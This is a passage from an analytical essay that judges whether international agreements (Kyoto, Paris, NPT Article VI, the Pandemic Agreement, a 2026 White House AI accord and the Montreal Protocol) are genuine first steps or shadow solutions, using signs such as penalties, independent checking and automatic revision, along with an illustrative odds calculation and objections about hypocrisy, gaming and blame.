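Funding is a good sign of a genuine first step once a parliament has voted for it, because voters then pay something now. Spending can also create defenders for a policy. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a Dutch subsidy for solar panels that parliament kept in 2023, although panels had become cheaper, because so many households had already bought panels. This made the policy durable but possibly wasteful. Pledges of money to other countries matter too. In a comment excerpted by Tsinghua University, F. Teng responds to the survey of climate experts by arguing that people should judge poorer countries' pledges to cut emissions together with pledges to finance those cuts.

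Independent checking matters because signatories have an interest in reporting success. The checkers need access to the facts and the freedom to say that a promise is too small. Even a good checker cannot tell whether a vague promise has been kept. Sprinz and Tørstad cite research by Tørstad and Wiborg showing that ambiguous climate targets make it hard to hold governments to account.

Penalties give a party a reason to keep its promise after its priorities change. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help in Hoffman and colleagues' synthesis of treaties outside trade and finance. But a penalty deters only a party that would lose a lot by leaving the treaty.

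An automatic revision makes the rules stricter unless somebody acts to stop it. This is much stronger than a date for more talks, which the United Nations forest forum also had. Governments can also delegate decisions, as many have done by giving a central bank an inflation target and letting it set interest rates. Sprinz and Tørstad note that even the European Union has never managed to create autonomous regulators for climate and the environment.

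How governments respond to bad news shows whether monitoring leads to action. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that governments had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase out worldwide by 2010, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions soon fell again. If the protocol's members had questioned the measurements or stopped paying for them, it would look much less like a genuine first step.

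Finally, it matters who bears the remaining risk. Signatories who would suffer from failure have a reason to make an agreement work. If the risk falls on people who had no say in the agreement, it meets one part of the definition of a shadow solution. This test can't settle the question alone, because even a very good climate treaty would leave some risk to later generations.

### Six agreements compared

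| Sign | Kyoto | Paris | NPT Article VI | Pandemic Agreement | White House accord, 2026 | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from what would have happened anyway | Small and disputed | Probably a few tenths of a degree | Unclear, since most cuts followed the end of the Cold War | None yet, as it is not in force | Unknown | Large |
| Duties due while signatories hold office | Few, since limits began 11 years later | New pledges every five years, with the largest cuts later | None | None yet | Yes, by January 2027 | A freeze within two years |
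| Money committed | Some, for credits from abroad | Promised, much of it for 2035 | None | Only "to the extent feasible" | The cost of staff and auditors | A fund from 1990 |
| Independent checking | Yes, of emissions | Yes, but not of whether pledges are adequate | None | Weak, since countries report on themselves | An auditor that each company chooses | Yes, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air |
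| Penalties | Yes, but members could leave | None | None | None | None | Trade bans, mainly against outsiders |
| Automatic revision | No | New pledges, but no set increase | No, and reviews need consensus | No | No | Regular reviews, and a two-thirds majority can tighten limits |
| Response to bad news | Canada left | Weak since the 2023 stocktake | Missed deadlines and three failed conferences | Too early to say | Too early to say | Faster phase-outs |
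| Who carries the remaining risk | Mostly later people | Mostly later people | Everyone, now and later | Everyone, especially people in poorer countries | The public, now and later | Later people, but much less of it |

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty least resembles a genuine first step, and this is more serious because the nuclear-weapon states have had more than fifty years to add what it lacks. The Pandemic Agreement has almost none of the signs of a genuine first step, though some could still appear once governments finish the annex on sharing viruses and vaccines. The White House accord does well only on timing, and its early deadlines cover procedures rather than results.

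Simply counting an agreement's good signs can be misleading. The Kyoto Protocol had penalties and outside review of emissions, which makes it look stronger on paper than the Paris Agreement, but it achieved little because the United States never joined and other countries could comply by buying surplus allowances.

The Montreal Protocol's good results on the list should also be treated with some caution, because anyone who draws up a list knowing that Montreal worked is likely to choose features it had. A fairer test would apply the list to dozens of agreements as they stood on the day of signing and see which ones grew. The Vienna Convention would have failed on almost every sign in March 1985, although governments had set a target date for a protocol. Anyone using the list then would have mistaken at least one important first step for a shadow solution.

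### How far should a sign change one's mind?

A simple calculation shows how informative a sign can be. The numbers are only illustrative, since researchers would first have to agree on which past agreements were shams to measure the real values.

Suppose that 50 of 100 weak agreements are shams and 50 are genuine first steps. If 40 of the shams and 20 of the genuine agreements have no penalties, an agreement without penalties has a 40 in 60 chance of being a sham, or 67 percent.

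Now suppose that 60 percent of the shams lack independent checking, compared with 20 percent of the genuine agreements. If lacking checking is unrelated to lacking penalties within each group, 24 of the 40 shams without penalties also lack checking, as do 4 of the 20 genuine agreements without penalties. An agreement that lacks both then has a 24 in 28 chance of being a sham, or 86 percent. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer. The odds of a sham start at 1 to 1, double to 2 to 1 when penalties are missing, and triple to 6 to 1 when checking is missing too.

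This multiplication is wrong if the signs tend to occur together. Suppose every agreement without independent checking also has no penalties. Thirty shams and 10 genuine agreements then lack both, so the chance that such an agreement is a sham is 30 in 40, or 75 percent. Multiplying the odds would still give 86 percent, because it counts some of the same evidence twice.

Many of the signs in the table probably occur together. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, a single reluctant government can get the penalties, the inspectors and the early deadlines all removed. We may then be able to infer from their absence that one party was reluctant, but very little about the others.

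The starting odds matter as well. If only 20 of the 100 agreements were shams, two independent signs of the same strength would raise the chance that an agreement is a sham from 20 to 60 percent. Someone who thinks most governments act in good faith can therefore reasonably be less sure that an agreement is a sham than a cynic who sees the same evidence.

### Objections to the charge

Critics can fairly object that nobody can see a government's motives. *The false promise of the better argument* similarly argues that genuine persuasion in international politics is "neither observable nor knowable", so scholars who look for it rely on their own view of which argument was better.

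The political theorist Jon Elster was less pessimistic and offered two criteria for telling a real change of mind from opportunism, which Damele quotes in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*. People who have really changed their minds may openly reject their earlier view and try to undo its effects, or they may accept an argument that goes against their own interests. Elster thought both criteria helpful but fallible. DuPont meets the first fairly well, since it gave up making CFCs after years of fighting regulation, but the second much less well, because it could sell substitutes.

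DuPont's motives made no difference to the ozone layer. Despite this objection, the list can still be used to find shadow solutions, because most of the signs concern terms and conduct rather than motives. It can't establish moral corruption, which depends on why people accepted the arguments they did.

The charge of corruption may also be impossible to refute. Gardiner suspects that people accept some arguments for geoengineering too easily. But he also writes that refusing to discuss geoengineering, for fear of seeming corrupt, does not protect a scientist from corruption. Both claims could be true of particular people, but together they leave no obvious way for anyone to show that they are not corrupt.

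Critics can use the list despite this objection, but only if they say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who calls the White House accord a sham could promise to withdraw the charge if, by the end of 2027, an auditor's finding has led a company to delay a model when there has been no recent accident. A critic of the Paris Agreement could promise to do the same if projected warming under current policies falls to a stated level by a stated date, not counting changes in method. Defenders should also set a test in advance, because otherwise they can excuse any amount of failure by saying "it's only a first step."

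The objection about feasibility is harder to answer, because weak terms may have been the best that anyone could get. In an article on climate policy, Baker and Roser argue that a gap between a country's international commitments and its national policy may be more than a broken promise. Judged by its consequences, the gap could in principle be part of how governments muddle through to a solution. An honest government that could get only a weak treaty might sign the same text as a dishonest one that wanted it weak.

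One way to tell them apart is to look at what a government does when nobody can block it. A minister who blames other countries for a weak pandemic treaty can still refill her own country's stockpile of masks. In 1985, the countries that wanted firm limits on sulphur signed a protocol without Britain. This test works badly where acting alone is dangerous or achieves little. A nuclear-armed state may have good reasons not to disarm by itself, and an AI company may sincerely believe that pausing alone would only help a more careless rival.

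Accusations may also drive people away. Preston worried that talk of moral corruption makes well-meaning geoengineering researchers defensive. Gardiner answered that he had not seen this happen, and that many scientists were already afraid of being drawn into something that would make injustice worse. This is one philosopher's experience of scientists, and governments may react differently, for example by leaving a treaty if they feel insulted.

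For this reason, criticising the terms is usually better than criticising the people who negotiated them. If critics complain that a treaty has no inspectors, a government can agree to some, but it has no comparable way to answer a charge of corruption. The list is still useful despite this objection if critics apply it to the terms, though even polite criticism may offend a government that wanted praise.

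### Can hypocrisy do some good?

Hypocrisy, which Gardiner counts among the strategies of moral corruption, can sometimes improve how people behave. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, compared the debates that produced the American constitution of 1787 with those of the French assembly of 1789–1791. As Damele explains, Elster argued that even selfish speakers may have to defend their claims by appealing to the common good. They then find it hard to back down, especially in front of an audience. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

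An insincere promise can still do some good. Suppose a minister who cares only about the next election declares that her country will protect future generations, and the following year she wants to approve a coal mine. Her opponents can quote her speech, and she may have to give up the mine or pay for new wind farms to look consistent.

Something like this may happen under the Paris Agreement. *Credibility dilemmas under the Paris Agreement* argues that governments that announce ambitious targets have to look for policies that justify them to an international audience. This could explain why some of them mentioned fossil fuel subsidy reform in their pledges despite the political risk. But mentioning a reform is much easier than cutting a subsidy, so this is only weak evidence that announcing a target constrains what a government does.

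Public promises can also make people stubborn. Elster found that the Americans, who met in secret, often argued better than the French, who debated in public and tried to outdo one another. A speaker can change his mind more easily in private. Damele gives the example of Amintore Fanfani, an Italian politician who in 1946, while a closed commission was drafting Italy's constitution, partly abandoned a motion he had sponsored. So the pressure that keeps a minister to a good promise can also keep her from admitting that her climate plan has failed.

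The list is still useful despite this objection, but critics should be slower to dismiss a promise just because the speaker is insincere. An insincere promise is most likely to bind the speaker if it is specific, others can check it, and somebody can embarrass or punish whoever breaks it. A promise as vague as "We will do our utmost for posterity" leaves a minister free to approve almost any mine.

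### Gaming the signs

Once people know which signs critics look for, they can produce those signs without taking real action. A government could pass a climate law that no court can enforce, pay consultants to write a plan, and appoint an inspector with no staff. It would appear to satisfy two of the three questions Rogelj and colleagues asked. The companies that signed the White House accord could each choose a lenient auditor.

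Some signs are harder to fake than others. A government can write a plan in a month, but it can't easily make its emissions fall for ten years without acting to cut them. Outsiders can also measure some results, as scientists did with CFC-11. The hardest evidence to fake usually comes last, so in the first year of an agreement critics have to rely mostly on its terms, which are the easiest part to make look serious.

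This objection therefore partly undermines the list, and critics should rely on the list less as an agreement gets older. It is reasonable to ask whether a treaty signed last month has penalties. If the treaty was signed twenty years ago, it makes more sense to ask whether anyone has paid a penalty and what has happened to the danger.

### Judging an agreement and blaming its authors

An agreement can be a shadow solution even if many of the people who wrote it deserve no blame. Suppose two delegates sign the same climate treaty. One, from a low-lying island, argued for penalties until the last night and tells reporters that the treaty is too weak to save her country. The other, from a large oil exporter, got the penalties removed and calls the treaty a historic victory for humanity.

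The treaty is equally weak whichever delegate one considers, and it would get the same result on the eight signs. To blame the second delegate, one would need to know what he understood about the danger, what instructions he had, and whether he could have accepted stronger terms. The evidence would be in minutes, memos and testimony, which may stay secret for decades. People can judge the treaty without waiting for that evidence, and start asking for the missing penalties at the next conference.
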